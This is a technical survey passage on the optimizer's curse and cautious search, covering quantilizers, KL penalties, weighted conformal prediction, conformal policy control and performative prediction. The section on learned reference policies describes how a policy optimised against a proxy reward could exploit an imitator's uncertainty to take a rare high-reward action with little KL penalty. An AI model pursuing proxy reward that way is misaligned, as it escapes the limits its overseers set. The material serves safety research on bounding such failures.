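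The choice of reference policy also matters. Lin and colleagues use a KL penalty too, but they replace the reference policy with the latest policy after every round. This keeps each policy close to the previous one, but the distance from the data can keep growing. The penalty makes training more stable, but protection against model errors has to come from the worst-case planning.

Early stopping limits the search by ending it after a fixed number of steps or at a fixed divergence. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning worked much like early stopping. The penalty halted the search sooner but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Coste and colleagues had better results when they combined a small KL penalty with a conservative ensemble. The combination prevented the late fall in the gold score without reducing performance.

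It is difficult to know when to stop the search. In the straight-line example, the predicted value rises steadily past the true optimum, so it doesn't indicate where to stop. Trabucco and colleagues found that the stopping point mattered less with conservative training, because the designs stayed good over a wider range of steps than with an ordinary surrogate.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* proposed a limit that bounds harm directly. A quantilizer ranks options by score and picks at random from the top share q of the reference distribution. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1% of the options that distribution would produce.

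No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If π_ref is the reference distribution and π_q the quantilizer's, then for any harm h(x) that is never negative,

Σ π_q(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(x) h(x).

If sampling from the reference distribution causes an expected harm of 0.0001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes an expected harm of at most 0.01. The proof doesn't assume anything about the size or location of the model's errors, and it doesn't require anyone to have identified the harm in advance. Similarly, best of K makes no option more than K times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so the expected harm is at most K times the reference level.

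A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an answer at most 100 times likelier, but a KL limit doesn't guarantee such a bound. In the earlier example with heavy tails, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.15 made a one-in-a-billion answer ten million times likelier.

The drawback of a quantilizer is a lower score. Suppose true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of a million options then has an average true value of 3.44, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 1.88. But if one option in 10,000 is disastrous and these options have the highest scores, the highest-scoring of a million is almost certain to be disastrous, while the quantilizer picks a disastrous option 1% of the time.

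The guarantee weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If a system picks from the top 10% ten times in a row, some sequences of choices can become 10¹⁰ times more likely than under the reference distribution. Applying the limit to complete plans avoids this but requires a reference distribution over them.

### When the reference is itself a learned model

For language models, the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate human text. Cohen and co-authors argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a KL penalty to such an imitator can fail even if the people it imitates are completely trustworthy. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about how these people behave, and the data can't rule out odd behaviour in situations that have never occurred.

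Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that people act normally until some unprecedented event and then do X forever. The real people would never do X, so a policy that does X after the event has an infinite divergence from them. But its divergence from the imitator is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, no matter how many actions follow. Over 1,000 actions, that is about 0.007 per action. Picking the best of 2,700 answers gives roughly the same total divergence. If X earns a high proxy reward for a long time, the penalty is far too small to prevent the policy from doing X.

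Cohen and co-authors propose making the imitator pessimistic, and sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses an imitator that keeps only the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible hypothesis gives an action a probability of 0.9 and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero, and the KL penalty then forbids it. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a human for help.

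The method needs the true hypothesis to stay on the list. If α is the plausibility threshold and w is the probability that the imitator initially gave to the true hypothesis, the chance of this is at least 1 − α/w. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, it is at least 99%. A lower threshold is safer but keeps more hypotheses, so the imitator asks for help more often. Cohen and co-authors accept that the need for human oversight may be a serious drawback, and their version of the imitator is impossible to compute in practice.

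The objection is a mathematical result about ideal imitators and very capable optimisers. Cohen and co-authors consider current systems too weak to show exactly this failure, though they take an experiment with a fine-tuned language model as a sign that it could matter in practice. A neural network also does not perform exact Bayesian inference, and it may give X a much higher or lower probability than an ideal imitator would. Even if a high-scoring policy with a small divergence exists, training may not find it.

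A limit on probability ratios would reduce this problem but not remove it. In the example, nearly all of the 6.9 comes from the first time the policy does X, because afterwards the imitator assigns a high probability to doing X again. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that used the imitator as its reference could start doing X with a probability of at most 1%, ten times the imitator's. A KL penalty would allow a probability of almost 100% if enough reward were at stake.

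### The price of caution

A cautious search gives up good options that the data cover poorly. In the example with one well-measured option worth 1, suppose one of the options with a single measurement is really worth 3. With the same margin of 3.28 standard errors, its penalised score averages −0.28, while the well-measured option's averages 0.67. The search misses the better option more than 80% of the time. The theorem allows this, since it permits a loss of up to twice the penalty at the best option, or about 6.6. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about pessimistic policies in general, which avoid poorly covered regions even if those regions have high true value.

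How much to give up depends on k, λ, α or β, and the developer needs true values from the region the search will reach to choose these well. Yu and colleagues say that λ should be larger if the uncertainty estimate is too low and smaller if it is too high, but an offline dataset can't show which is true outside the data. Trabucco and colleagues replace α with a limit on how far predictions for the designs found may exceed predictions for the data. They use one limit for all continuous problems and another for all discrete ones. That worked on their benchmark, where the true scores were available for checking, but a designer who uses the same limits on a new problem has to assume that it resembles the benchmark problems.

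Choosing q is easier in one respect, because the limit on harm depends only on the reference distribution, which the developer can sample. If 30,000 samples contain no disaster, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and q = 0.01 then keeps the risk below 1%. But only about 300 of these samples are in the top 1%, and only three are in the top 0.01%, so they give the developer little evidence about whether a smaller q would still find better options or only larger errors.

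## Prediction sets that stay valid when the model chooses its own test cases

With conformal prediction, the user chooses only a tolerable error rate and has no penalty weight to tune. The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which a search breaks. However, a designer who runs the search usually knows, or can work out, how likely it was to propose each option, which is enough to restore the guarantee.

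### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, define the problem in three steps:

1. The designer draws n training inputs independently from a distribution p_train and measures their outcomes.
2. The training data determine a new distribution of inputs, p_search, usually through a model fitted to them.
3. The search draws a new input from p_search, and its outcome follows the same input-outcome relation as before.

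This is called feedback covariate shift, where "covariate" is a statistical term for an input. The training data can determine p_search in any way that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. The third step is realistic for proteins because a protein's brightness doesn't depend on how someone found its sequence.

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the new case's residual is equally likely to hold any rank among the known residuals. A search violates this assumption because the new input comes from a different distribution and depends on the training outcomes, including their errors.

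The dependence is a problem even when the distribution stays the same on average. Suppose two designs are equally good and equally common in the training data, and the search picks whichever measured higher. It picks each half the time, so an adjustment based only on how often each design appears would change nothing. Yet the measurement of the chosen design is too high on average, like the hospital's estimates for its two equally good treatments.

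### Weighting the calibration cases

The cheapest repair keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data, as in the melting-point example. They then have no influence on the new design, so only the change in distribution remains. Tibshirani and others had solved that problem in 2019, and Fannjiang and colleagues use their solution. It starts from the likelihood ratio

v(x) = p_search(x) / p_train(x),

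which is the number of times likelier the search has made the input x. Suppose we have nine calibration cases and one designed case, but don't know which is which. The chance that a particular case is the designed one is its v divided by the sum of v over all ten. These chances replace the equal weights of one tenth. To find the margin for 90% coverage, the analyst sorts the residuals and adds up their weights from the smallest residual upwards until the total reaches 90%. The new case's residual is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

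With equal weights, the nine residuals in the melting-point example give the same margin as before, 4.0 degrees. If the search has made the new protein just under four times as likely as the average calibration case, the new protein carries 30% of the weight and the nine calibration cases share the other 70%. They can't reach 90%, so the margin is infinite and the interval contains every temperature. These nine cases can support at most 70% coverage, with a margin of 4.0 degrees.

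More calibration data can make the interval finite again. Over the training distribution, v averages 1, so its values across m calibration cases add up to about m. The 90% interval is finite only if v(x) is at most a ninth of that total. The protein in the example would need about 35 calibration cases, and a design that the search made 1,000 times more likely would need about 9,000. Best of K can make an option up to K times more likely, so a search through 1,000 candidates may need 9,000 calibration measurements. Measuring all 1,000 candidates would be less work, unless the designer can reuse the calibration data for many searches.

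The search also needs some randomness. If it always returns the highest-scoring option, that option has probability 1 and every other option has probability 0. Unless the calibration data contain the chosen option, every calibration case then has zero weight, and the interval is infinite however many cases there are.

### Using every measurement twice

Splitting the data is wasteful when a laboratory has only a hundred measurements. The main method of Fannjiang and colleagues uses all of them for both training and calibration. To decide whether a value y belongs in the prediction set for a new design x, the analyst pretends to have measured x and found y. This makes n + 1 complete cases. For each one, the analyst trains a model on the other n and records the residual of the case left out. Case i then gets a weight proportional to

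v(X_i; others) = p_search(X_i; others) / p_train(X_i),

where p_search(X_i; others) is the probability that the search would have proposed X_i if the other n cases had been the training data. Replacing an old case with (x, y) changes the model slightly, and so changes what the search would have proposed. The analyst therefore has to recompute the ratio for each left-out case and each candidate value y. After rescaling the weights to sum to one, the analyst includes y if the residual of (x, y) is no larger than the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 residuals.

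Fannjiang and colleagues prove that this set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, for any model and any number of training cases. To see why, suppose we see all n + 1 cases in random order, including the new design with its true outcome. The input-outcome relation is the same for every case, so it cancels when we calculate the probability that case i is the designed one. That probability equals the case's weight. The designed case's residual is therefore a weighted draw from the n + 1 residuals, and it lies at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

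The theorem requires the search to propose only inputs that the training distribution could have produced. It still applies if an input was very unlikely under that distribution, but the prediction set will then usually be infinite. Fannjiang and Listgarten use the term "radical novelty" for goals such as an enzyme for a reaction that no known protein catalyses. A search for such an enzyme would probably end up among inputs that are very unlikely or impossible under the training distribution.

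With 96 measurements and 111 candidate values of y, the full calculation would require training 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, 97 fits are enough because each prediction is a linear function of y. A faster approximation computes the likelihood ratio once, from the original model, and uses it for every case and every y. This approximation has no guarantee under feedback covariate shift. In the protein tests below, it usually gave wider intervals than necessary, and it came closer to the full method when there were more data or the search was weaker.

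### Tests on proteins

Most designed proteins have no measured outcome to check an interval against, so Fannjiang and colleagues used a case where a laboratory had already measured every candidate. Two fluorescent proteins differ at 13 positions, and the data give the red and blue brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations. In each trial, they drew 96, 192 or 384 proteins at random, fitted a ridge regression to them, and then drew one designed protein with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). With λ = 0, every protein is equally likely to be chosen. With λ = 6, a protein whose predicted brightness is one unit higher is about 400 times as likely to be chosen.

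Each setting had 2,000 trials. For blue brightness, coverage stayed close to the guaranteed 90% and reached at most 92.4%, with 96 measurements and λ = 6. The intervals were therefore hardly wider than the guarantee required, but the required width was often large. With 96 measurements and λ = 4, and with 96 or 192 measurements and λ = 6, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness in the data, so although valid, they gave the designer no information.

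The second test used data on the protein shell, or capsid, of a virus that carries genes in gene therapy. The outcome was how well each of more than 8.5 million variants packaged its genetic cargo. With so much data, Fannjiang and colleagues could train a neural network and keep 10,000 cases for calibration. Coverage was very close to 90% across seven search strengths, with 500 trials at each. Almost no prediction sets were infinite at λ = 4 or below, but more than 17% were at λ = 7, the strongest setting.

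An infinite interval always contains the true value, so it raises average coverage. If 20% of a method's intervals are infinite and its overall coverage is exactly 90%, the finite ones contain the true value only 87.5% of the time. The 90% guarantee holds on average over training sets and designed proteins, not for any particular protein. If a designer draws 100 proteins from p_search and makes only the one with the highest prediction, the guarantee doesn't cover that protein unless the weights account for this extra selection step.

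The intervals are also valid only for the measured outcome. In the fluorescence data, this was a score for how much more common a sequence became after a machine sorted cells by brightness. If such a score is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, valid intervals for it don't help.

The distributions in both tests were known or nearly known. This is fairly realistic, because laboratories often create training proteins by mutating a known sequence at random with known probabilities, and the designer chooses the search. There is no known formula for p_search when the search repeatedly modifies a random starting sequence, but the designer can run the search many times to estimate how often it proposes each kind of sequence. How well the guarantee holds then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

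### Many rounds of search

In 2023, Stanton, Maddox and Wilson built weighted conformal sets into Bayesian optimisation. They restricted the search to regions where the sets stayed below a certain width. They noted that the theory didn't yet cover rounds after the first, where each new input depends on all the earlier results.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, filled the gap. They ask the same question as before: given n + 1 cases in no particular order, how likely is it that case i came last? If f is the joint probability density of the cases in a given order, the answer is

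P(case i came last) = Σ f(orders that end with i) / Σ f(all orders).

If every order is equally likely, the formula gives the equal weights of ordinary conformal prediction. If only the last case came from a search, it gives the weights of Fannjiang and colleagues. The formula needs no other assumption about f, so weighted conformal sets exist for any process that has a density.

To use the formula in full, the analyst has to know f and add up every order. Ten cases have 3,628,800 orders, and 20 cases have more than 10¹⁸. Prinster and colleagues accept that the general version is impractical. The problem is easier when software chooses the inputs. The input-outcome relation contributes the same factor to every order and cancels, so the analyst needs only the probabilities with which the software chose each input. Their practical algorithms approximate the remaining sum, and they report that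 these kept their coverage in simulated protein design and active learning, where competing methods lost it. (In active learning, a model chooses which cases people should label next.)

### Why valid sets cannot choose the policy

The fluorescence experiment shows why a designer might use prediction sets to choose the search strength, λ. For blue brightness, the chance that an interval lay entirely above the brightness of one of the two original proteins kept rising up to λ = 6. For red brightness, it fell once λ exceeded 2, because the intervals widened faster than the predictions rose. Predicted brightness kept rising with λ for both colours, so the predictions alone would not have revealed this decline. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend comparing values of λ and choosing one with an acceptable balance between predicted brightness and interval width.

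Their theorem covers a value of λ fixed in advance. If the designer looks at the intervals for several values and then picks one, the choice depends on the same data as the intervals. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that this dependence voids the guarantee. The reason is the optimizer's curse. Suppose 20 policies all have a true risk of 12%, the limit is 10%, and each risk estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A single policy has a 9% chance of appearing safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 appears safe is 85%. Estimates from the same calibration data share some errors, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem.

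The restricted Bayesian optimisation of 2023 had a related difficulty, because the width of each prediction set depended on the search distribution, which itself depended on where the sets were narrow.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

Prinster and colleagues make the choice of policy part of the calibration. They start from a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is known to be at most the tolerated level α, and an optimised policy π that nobody has tested. The loss can be any bounded quantity, such as 1 for a protein that can't be produced and 0 for one that can. For a cap β, the controlled policy gives each action a a probability proportional to

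min{π(a), β π₀(a)}.

As an example, suppose there are three possible actions and, unknown to the developer, action C always violates the constraint.

| Policy | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Cap β = 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Cap β = 10 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Optimised policy, no cap | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The limited probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to one, so an action can become more than β times as likely as it was under the safe policy. With β = 10, C becomes 33 times as likely.

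The developer chooses the cap using data from the safe policy. The method weights each recorded action by its probability under the controlled policy divided by its probability under the safe one, and estimates the risk as the weighted average of the recorded losses. To be cautious, it adds one imaginary action with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. It starts with a cap so low that the controlled policy equals the safe one, raises the cap step by step, and stops before the estimate exceeds α.

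Suppose α is 10% and the developer has 100 recorded actions, of which 90 are A, nine are B and one is C. The method sets a cap of about 1.1, which gives C a probability of 5.3%. With 1,000 actions in the same proportions, the imaginary action matters less, and C's probability rises to 9.2%. A sample of 100 actions from the safe policy has a 37% chance of including no C. The recorded losses would then all be zero, but the imaginary action would still keep C's probability at about 10%.

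The developer can sample from the controlled policy by drawing actions from the optimised policy and accepting each with probability min{1, β π₀(a)/π(a)}. With 1,000 recorded actions, the developer would accept every A and B but only about one C in 40. This requires no retraining, so the same two policies can serve users with different tolerances.

A quantilizer also limits how much more likely a bad action can become, but it relies on a worst-case bound. Here the calibration data show which of the more likely actions cause losses, so the policy can move much further from the safe policy when those actions are harmless.

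The data still influence the choice of cap, so the proof has to limit the resulting bias. Raising the cap by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. If replacing one calibration case hardly moves the cap, it hardly changes the policy either. Write ε for the expected relative change in the cap when one case replaces another, and B for the largest possible loss. The theorem then gives

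expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.118 instead of the requested 0.1.

The result also depends on having a safe policy. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement, since a developer who knows little can set α high enough for any reasonable baseline to qualify. But with a high α, the guarantee also permits a high risk.

### What the experiments tested

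In their first experiment, Prinster and colleagues used medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo and split into single claims by another model. The task was to keep only the claims whose confidence was above some threshold, while limiting the share of kept claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share. If an answer contains a true claim with confidence 0.6 and a false one with confidence 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 removes the true claim and raises the false share from 50% to 100%. Earlier conformal methods for limiting an average loss assumed that a stricter setting never increases the loss.

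Over 25 random splits of the data, the new method kept the share of false claims at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. This is evidence for the underlying calibration method, but it doesn't test the likelihood-ratio cap, because the experiment involved no policy change.

The other two experiments do. In the first, a Gaussian process chose which records to add to its training data, using datasets on a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and health care use. Records that differed from the dominant pattern were likely to break an artificial constraint, and the model was also most uncertain about them. The cap held the violation rate at the target of 20% while the model's test error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap.

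In the second, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Each sequence had 32 positions, with 32 possible symbols at each, and many sequences broke the problem's rules. Without a cap, the share of invalid proposals soon rose above 80%. With the cap, the developers could control this share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. Tolerances this high are far from safe in the ordinary sense, but the result shows that controlling the search can make it more efficient when failures only waste time.

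The exact weights take too long to compute after many rounds. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat all the past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. This approximation worked well in these tests, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it assumes exact weights.

### From average risk to high probability

A method can keep the average risk at 10% even if half of all possible calibration sets lead to a policy with no risk and the other half lead to one with a risk of 20%. A hospital that deploys a single policy may want more assurance. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to keep the risk of the chosen policy below a limit α with probability at least 1 − δ at every round.

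The method starts with a finite list of candidate policies and estimates the risk of each. It then uses a bootstrap to simulate how far the estimates could be too low, and records the largest shortfall among all the candidates in each simulation. It adds the 1 − δ quantile of these shortfalls to every estimate and allows only policies whose adjusted estimates are below α. If there are none, the system uses a known safe policy. The correction works for whichever policy the system picks because it covers all the candidates at once, like the simultaneous intervals that limit the optimizer's curse.

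The proof is asymptotic, so the actual probability approaches the guaranteed one only as the number of rounds grows. The proof also requires every policy to give every action some minimum probability. Conformal Policy Control has a weaker guarantee, on average risk, but it holds for a finite amount of data when the weights are exact.

Guo and colleagues also propose a faster way to approximate the weights. They make a table of the probability that each policy gives to each recorded action, with a row for each policy and a column for each action. They then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each sums to one. The last row gives the weights for the new policy.

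The approximation can be poor when there are few data. Suppose the old policy chooses A 75% of the time and B 25%, and the new one does the reverse. Each policy acts once, and the recorded actions are one A and one B. The chance that the new policy produced the B is 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90%. But the rows and columns of the table already sum to one, so the approximation leaves this weight at 75%. Guo and colleagues report that the error was small in their tests, which used more data.

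In 500 runs each of a breast cancer diagnosis task and a stock investment task, the method kept the risk below its limit with the intended frequency. The limits were a 4% rate of missed cancers and a 10% chance of picking the worst investment. Guo and colleagues also report good results on safety questions for a language model and on the medical claims from the previous paper. Neither of these last two tests involved feedback, because the safety test used a sequence of language models fixed in advance and the medical test had no policy updates.

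### When the surroundings react

All the weighted methods assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. Suppose a self-driving car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps a safe distance from it. If the car drives faster, the pedestrian may wait at the kerb instead of crossing. The pedestrian then behaves differently for the same predicted path, so errors recorded at the lower speed no longer show how large the errors will be. Nobody knows the probabilities of the pedestrian's reactions, so the developer can't calculate weights to correct for this.

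Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, widen the prediction set instead. The car begins with a cautious plan and a distance large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres around the predicted path. The developers record how far pedestrians actually stray from their predicted paths under this plan, and conformal prediction turns the records into a new radius. Before changing the plan, they add the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that the change could cause:

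new radius = calibrated radius + sensitivity × size of the policy change.

Suppose the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres, the new plan changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s² at any moment, and each 1 m/s² of change can shift the pedestrian by at most 0.5 metres. The new radius is then 1.4 metres, and the car can pass closer than before. A change of 2 m/s² would require a radius of 2.2 metres, which is more than the cautious plan needed, so the method favours small steps. The method resembles the guarantee against adversarial changes to an input, with the policy update in place of the attack. The developers then drive with the new plan, collect new records and repeat the procedure.

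Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want the guarantee to hold, with high probability, for the particular calibration data collected, so they need many recorded runs. Their formula gives a minimum of 150 per update for 95% confidence that a set has at least 90% coverage. They also give conditions under which the radius and the plan converge over repeated updates, and demonstrate the method on a car-and-pedestrian example and a quadcopter.

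The sensitivity is the hardest number to justify. The method assumes that the pedestrian's behaviour changes by at most a known factor times the change in the car's. But a pedestrian may cross in front of a car at one speed and turn back at a slightly higher one. A factor large enough to cover that jump would make the radius too wide for the car to pass.

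## Repeated rounds of search and new data

Many searches run in rounds. For example, a laboratory makes the proteins that a model selected, measures them, and trains the model on the results before the next round. The new measurements correct the model where it searched, but they provide little information about the options it didn't select. In some settings, decisions based on the model also change the outcomes it predicts.

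### Errors that feedback does not correct

Suppose option A has a true value of 5 and option B a true value of 6, but the first estimates are 7 for A and 4 for B. In each round, the chooser tries the option with the higher estimate, then updates that estimate to the average of the option's first estimate and all its later measurements. For simplicity, every later measurement equals the true value.

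| Before round | Estimate of A | Overstatement of A | Estimate of B | Understatement of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.67 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.20 | 0.20 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 0.02 | 4 | 2 |

The error in A's estimate almost disappears, but the error in B's estimate never changes because the chooser never tries B. The chooser loses 1 in every round, and the records show no problem because A performs as predicted. The chooser would try B only if A turned out to be worth less than 4.

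Denrell and March described this pattern in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Suppose a familiar option is always worth 0, and a new one is also worth 0 on average but has symmetric noise in every trial. The chooser keeps trying the new option while its average result stays above 0. Half of all choosers stop after the first trial, 82% by the tenth, and 94% by the hundredth. If the noise is normal and the new option is better on average by half a standard deviation, about 47% of choosers still eventually give it up.

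Bayesian optimisation addresses this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In the example with A and B, suppose each measurement has a standard error of 1 and the chooser adds two standard errors to each estimate. B then scores 6. A's score falls below 6 before round 8, so the chooser tries B and stays with it. Pessimism discourages trying B, because subtracting two standard errors lowers its score to 2. The bonus works only if the stated uncertainty is large enough. If the model gave B a standard error of 0.5, B would score 5, A's score would always be higher, and the chooser would never discover the mistake.

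### Calibrating on a selected record

A record of chosen options can also mislead someone trying to correct for the optimizer's curse. One popular correction is to calculate how far past estimates exceeded outcomes on average and subtract that amount from new estimates. Planners call this reference class forecasting, and the UK Department for Transport has used it to appraise large projects. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) examines this correction when the past projects are the ones that looked good enough to carry out.

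In their example, an entrepreneur can pay a cost c, below 0.5, to carry out a project whose revenue is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The revenue estimate equals the true revenue with probability p and is otherwise an unrelated random number between 0 and 1. The estimates are therefore unbiased when averaged over all projects. The entrepreneur sees outcomes only for completed projects, calculates the average overstatement b among them, and carries out a new project if its estimate minus b is at least c.

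With c = 0.4 and p = 0.6, an entrepreneur who starts with no correction accepts every project with an estimate of at least 0.4. The average overstatement among these is 0.08, so the cutoff rises to 0.48. Projects above the new cutoff have an average overstatement of 0.096, which raises the cutoff again. The process settles where b causes exactly the selection that produces b:

b = c(1 − p)/(1 + p), with a cutoff of 2c/(1 + p).

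Here b is 0.1 and the cutoff is 0.5. Someone who knew how revenues and estimates were related would accept every project with an estimate above 0.33. The entrepreneur rejects profitable projects and would have done better with no correction. The average profit per available project is 0.125 with the correction, 0.132 without it, and 0.133 with the best cutoff.

The correction can also help. In a second example, revenues and errors are independent and standard normal, the cost is 1, and the best cutoff is 2. Antler and Bachi put the entrepreneur's cutoff at just under 2.34, but that figure is based on a standard deviation of 1 for the estimates instead of √2. With the right standard deviation, it is about 2.56. Their conclusion still holds, because someone who took the estimates at face value would use a cutoff of 1 and lose money on average, while the entrepreneur makes nearly 80% of the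 best possible profit.

The problem comes from applying one discount to every estimate. High estimates overstate revenue more than middling ones do, and the record contains mostly high estimates, so the discount is too large for projects near the cutoff. In both examples, a regression of revenue on the estimate would give the right answer even from the selected record, because expected revenue rises in a straight line with the estimate. If the true relationship is curved, the regression extrapolates wrongly below the cutoff, and the entrepreneur may be too cautious or too bold.

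The contents of the record also matter. In a 2018 model by Jehiel, the record lists the revenues of completed projects but not the estimates that led to their selection. Entrepreneurs who form new impressions of those projects become too optimistic. Antler and Bachi's model shows that transport planners who subtract the average past error correct too much if cost estimates influenced which projects went ahead. The original estimates may still have been biased, so some correction may still be right.

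### Forecasts that change the outcome

In feedback covariate shift, the model influences which inputs arrive, but the outcome for a given input stays the same. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that also change the outcomes. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss. A model θ* is performatively stable if

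θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*).

If people act on a performatively stable model, retraining on the resulting data gives the same model back. A performatively optimal model instead minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ), which accounts for the different data that a different model would produce.

Suppose a hospital forecasts the risk that a certain type of patient will fall. Without extra care the risk is 60%, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts enough extra care to lower the actual risk by half a point. After each round, the hospital sets the forecast to the rate it just observed.

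| Round | Forecast | Actual rate of falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 41.25% |
| Stable point | 40% | 40% |

The first forecast was correct for the old data but 30 points too high once nurses acted on it. Each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from the stable point. If each point in the forecast lowered the risk by a full point, retraining would make the forecast alternate between 60% and 0% forever, even though a forecast of 30% would be stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if changes to the model shift the data little enough and the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge.

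A stable point may not exist. Suppose patients always fall without a nurse's help and never fall with it, and nurses help only those with a forecast risk of at least 50%. Any forecast of 50% or more then leads to no fall, and any lower forecast leads to a fall. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the cases in which stability is achievable by proving that learning algorithms with low regret, which do nearly as well as the best fixed model in hindsight, lead to performative stability.

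A stable forecast is not always the most accurate one. In the hospital example, the stable forecast is 40%, but a forecast of 42.5% has the lowest expected squared error, even though the actual rate would then be 38.75%. Overstating the risk slightly makes falls rarer and so easier to predict. Neither forecast is best for the patients, since a forecast of 100% would lower the rate to 10%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its own data and still make forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its calibration is not evidence that the hospital is giving the right amount of care.

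### Reusing a test set

Developers often test a model, change it, and test it again on the same cases. Each score influences the next version, so the developers are searching for a high test score.

This can go wrong quickly. Suppose the labels of 1,000 test cases are coin tosses, so no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. A developer submits K classifiers that guess at random, sees each one's test score, reverses every classifier that scored below 50%, and combines all K by majority vote.

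| Number of tests K | Best single classifier's test score | Majority vote's test score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The first column of scores shows the ordinary optimizer's curse. The majority vote inflates the score much more because it combines a little information about the test labels from every score. A standard 95% interval for a single classifier extends only about 3 points either way. Few developers would construct such a vote on purpose, but anyone who keeps each change that raises the test score and discards the rest is doing a weaker version of the same thing.

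In 2015, Dwork and co-authors proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the holdout cases and can only ask a program questions, such as how accurate a classifier is. The program calculates the answer on both the training and holdout data. If the two agree within a slightly randomised tolerance, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout cases. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added and counts that answer towards a fixed limit. In the coin-toss example, the analyst would fit the training labels, and the program would then report that the majority vote's accuracy on the holdout cases is about 50%.

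The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them draw on the budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs new cases. The method keeps answers accurate only for the distribution the holdout cases came from, so it doesn't help when a search leaves that distribution.

### Adaptive conformal inference

When outcomes arrive after every prediction, a forecaster can widen the prediction sets after a miss and narrow them after a success. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by adjusting the error rate that they use to build the set. If α is the target error rate and err(t) is 1 when the set at time t misses the outcome and 0 otherwise, the rule is

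α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and their choice of γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. A lower α(t) gives a wider set. If it falls below zero, the set contains every possible outcome, and if it rises above one, the set is empty.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T rounds, the total change in α(t) is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. But α(t) can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ, because an infinite set can't miss and an empty one can't succeed. The observed error rate therefore differs from α by at most

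(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT).

This holds for every sequence of data, however it was generated. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) treats the problem as a game in which a malicious opponent may choose the data. The method therefore works for a search even when the probability of each proposal is unknown, whereas the weighted conformal sets in the previous section need those probabilities.

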